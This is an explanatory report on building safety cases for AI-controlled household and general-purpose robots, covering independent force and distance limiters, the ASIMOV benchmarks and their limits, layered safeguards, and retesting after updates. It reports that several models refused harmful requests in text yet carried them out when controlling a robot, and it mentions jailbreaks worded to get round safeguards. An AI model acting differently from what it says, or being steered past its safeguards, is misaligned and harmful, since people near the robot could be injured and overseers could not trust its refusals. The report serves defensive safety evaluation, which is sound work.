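If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot approaching at 1 metre a second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, the gap between them shrinks by 1.1 metres before the robot stops. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives halting when a person is within half a metre as an example of a rule with a clear threshold. Half a metre would be too late for this robot at full speed, although it could be enough if the robot had already slowed down.

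The paper points out that simple monitoring programs can easily enforce such rules without a language model. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar layer of checks on physical limits, the permitted workspace, distance from people, authorisation and time limits while the robot is running, along with an independent emergency stop. Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026) proposes a safeguarding platform of hardware and software, which is still a concept.

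Independent limits greatly reduce the testing needed because the maker can test the limiter once rather than for every task. Suppose the model sends the arm dangerously close to someone in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and the limiter fails to stop it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those cases. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous contact happens less than once in a million tasks. The maker needs about 300 trials to test the model and 30,000 to test the limiter, compared with 3 million to show the combined rate directly, though overall confidence drops to about 90 per cent. Engineers can also estimate how often a simple circuit will fail from the known reliability of its parts, which nobody can do for a neural network.

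This works only if the limiter is separate from the model. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's planner, stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. That is useful, but the model itself triggers the stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the previous generation's equivalent feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot maker therefore can't use the feature in place of a limiter. The limiter also needs a way to stop a balancing robot without making it fall.

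### Slow and gentle harm

The main objection to physical limits is that many harmful acts are slow and gentle. A robot can put a blanket on a space heater with less force than it takes to fold a towel.

| Harmful act | What force, speed and distance limits would detect | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing bleach and ammonia | Nothing | Reading the labels and knowing the chemistry |
| Leaving plastic on a stove | Nothing | Recognising the stove and checking whether it is hot |
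| Serving peanuts to someone with an allergy | A person nearby, as at any meal | Knowing about the allergy |
| Serving spoiled milk | A person nearby | A sense of smell |
| Lifting a jar by a lid that someone has loosened | Nothing until the jar falls | Remembering that the lid is loose |
| Filming someone in the bathroom | Perhaps a person nearby | A camera that switches off, or a ban on entering the room |

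Most of these examples come from Sinha and colleagues, who describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judging whether an act is safe depends more on context, and the harm tends to come later. The limits fail because they react to what the robot is doing now, and the fire may start an hour after the robot has put down the blanket and left the room.

Makers can still prevent some of these acts by simple means, such as a locked cupboard for chemicals or a map that excludes the bathroom. Others can't be prevented by better judgement alone, since a robot with no sense of smell may serve spoiled milk however intelligent it is. That leaves many ordinary household dangers that a robot can prevent only by understanding the situation.

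### Relying on the model's judgement

Google DeepMind has done the most visible work on measuring whether models have that understanding. It introduced its first ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The paper argues that semantic safety has become an immediate concern because companies are giving vision-language models control of robots that can touch people.

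Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. To avoid inventing accidents from nothing, they started from real injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old had taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. A model turned such reports into short scenarios with a possible action for a robot, such as telling the grandmother, and people supplied the correct answers. The benchmark has three parts:

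- 319 written scenarios, with multiple-choice questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action.
- 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds, in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- 164 generated pictures, each with a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The model has to point to objects the robot can safely handle, and commits a violation if it points to one that breaks the limit.

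| Test (models from September 2025) | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judging from text whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judging the effect of an action on safety | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judging how severe the risk is after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
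| Choosing the last moment to intervene in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respecting the limits of the robot's body | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models could supply a great deal of information about injuries but were worse at applying it to actions, pictures and particular bodies. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 per cent lower with video than with text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 per cent lower. Small models, which are the easiest to run on a robot's own computer, generally did worse than large ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of when to intervene was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover 1.2 metres.

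These models are more than a year old, and their successors are probably better. Jindal and colleagues already found that more time to reason improved every model's scores, and that further training on examples of reasoning about a robot's limits produced models that respected those limits better than all the leading models did.

The benchmark has other weaknesses as evidence for a safety case. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed. This makes the scoring fairer but leaves out the unclear situations where judgement matters most. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped create the scenarios and was one of the models tested on them, though human answers limit any advantage it gained.

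The benchmark's small size is a more basic problem. A model with no violations in the 164 pictures could still have a true violation rate of 18 in 1,000, so even a perfect score could not support the modest claim made for the box-moving robot. ASIMOV-2.0 is good at finding weaknesses and comparing models, but it is too small to show that dangerous mistakes are rare.

Jindal and colleagues also test answers rather than actions, but a safety case has to cover what the robot does. Sinha and colleagues list disagreement between a robot's reasoning and its actions as a type of misalignment. Several models that refused harmful requests in text carried them out when they controlled a robot.

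Google DeepMind's next benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing actions. Parada announced it on 30 July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests a planner that is in charge of a VLA, and Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the abilities it measures:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or too unlike its training
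- asking a person for help when the instruction or scene is unclear

This is a sensible list because it covers the connection between planner and policy, where many of the problems with general robots arise. Neither the announcement nor the benchmark's page gives any scores. In its description of ER 2, Google DeepMind refers readers to the *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report* for the results of the agentic and uncertainty tests. It also reports that ER 2 complies with Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. That comparison has little bearing on whether a robot will leave plastic on a stove.

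*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it measures how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't certify a whole system. This gap helps justify the additional layers *ARC* proposes, which is a reason for caution, but the point is right because the same planner could be fairly safe with a small padded arm and dangerous with a heavy industrial one.

In November, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well a model resists jailbreaks, requests worded to get round its safeguards. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them. This is a very good result for one or two attempts, but less reassuring if someone keeps trying.

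Evidence from robot tests is mixed. Refusals were rare in RoboHarm, as Popular AI reported. With Zhu and colleagues' scene-based checks, models did well in simulation but could not complete real tasks that involved a blade near a person.

The main objection to this strategy is that nobody can yet put a trustworthy upper limit on how often a model will misjudge a new situation. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* suggests a minimum requirement, that a model should consistently obey a numerical rule about distance before anyone trusts it with vaguer goals. This test can rule a model out, but passing it proves little, because a model that reliably keeps half a metre from people may still fail to identify which cleaning products react with each other.

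### Combining the strategies

Makers can combine strategies. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause an accident.

A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches dangerous situations the first one misses. If a planner misses 10 per cent of dangerous situations and a separate check also misses 10 per cent, together they will miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same blurry camera image, they may miss nearly the same situations, and the combined rate could stay close to 10 per cent. A second language model is therefore a weaker addition to a safety case than a limiter with its own sensor.

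On present evidence, a maker can use independent limits to support a numerical claim about collisions and crushing, and can use restrictions to exclude the worst materials and places. The model's judgement reduces the remaining semantic risk, but the maker can't yet say with much confidence by how much. An honest safety case would include that uncertainty in its claim.

No maker of a general-purpose commercial robot appears to have published a full safety case, though some may have private ones for customers or regulators. Google DeepMind's safety material is the nearest public equivalent, but it covers models that other companies put into their robots. DeepMind tells prospective testers that it hasn't tried its models on every make of robot and that the testers are responsible for using the models safely. The full case must therefore come from whoever sells the finished robot.

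### When to make a new case

A safety case applies to one version of a robot in one context, and general-purpose robots change quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the successor to Gemini Robotics 2 on 10 November, little more than three months after Gemini Robotics 2 came out in July. A maker that had just finished a safety case based on the July model would already have had to decide how much of it still applied.

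| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Test results for every task that uses the model | Repeat the tests and look for new abilities |
| New tool or hand | Force limits and the hazard list | Reassess every task that could involve the tool |
| New planner | The range of tasks, the order of steps and the refusal rate | Test whole jobs again, including unrequested steps |
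| New site or new people nearby | The operational design domain | Check each assumption about the place and the people |
| An accident, a near miss or an undeclared task in the robot's records | The completeness of the hazard list | Find the gap before continuing that kind of work |

An update can introduce a hazard while making the robot better at its job. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes simulated robots whose control software improved through experience. All seven unsafe episodes in the tests came from improved versions. In each case, the back of a gripper's finger, which hung 12 millimetres below the fingertip, touched the table. The robot's tools reported only the position of the tip, so the software could not detect the danger. Two of the earlier versions grasped things less often, so they had fewer chances to make this mistake. Even so, a maker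 that tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

A new tool can make even the independent limits inadequate. A padded gripper that applies fifty newtons over five square centimetres gives a firm push. The same force along a knife edge five centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide produces a thousand times the pressure. A safety case that relied on the force limiter would then be wrong, even though the limiter was still working correctly.

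When a robot gets a new planner, the limits on its force and speed usually remain valid, as long as the planner can't change them, but the list of its possible tasks does not. Rao describes how Gemini 4 Argon controlled Boston Dynamics' Spot and had it practise in simulation until it could step on the pedal of a rubbish bin to throw away cans. A safety case that assumed Spot used its legs only for walking would need revision, even though the robot's body had not changed.

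Makers can reduce the work needed for a new safety case by building the old one in separate parts. If the evidence for the emergency stop doesn't depend on the model, it remains valid after a model update. Ten robots can repeat 3,000 trials of one important task in about 25 hours, at five minutes a trial, so a maker can retest the most common and most dangerous tasks after every update.

For the rest, Sinha and colleagues want evaluation to be continuous, as it already is for self-driving cars, with separate measures for failures of different severity. Robots in use produce data quickly. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each doing 20 tasks a day, completes a million tasks in 50 days. That is far more than any laboratory could stage, and the tasks are the ones customers ask for.

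The drawback is that this makes customers and their families part of the test. If the true rate of hazardous failures were 1 in 1,000, that fleet would have 20 of them a day while the maker gathered its evidence. A safer approach is to send each update to a few supervised robots first, and to more only as they complete more tasks without a hazardous failure. The maker would also need a way to return every robot to the previous version. It can't do this for a model the owner downloaded or an outside planner that its supplier has replaced.
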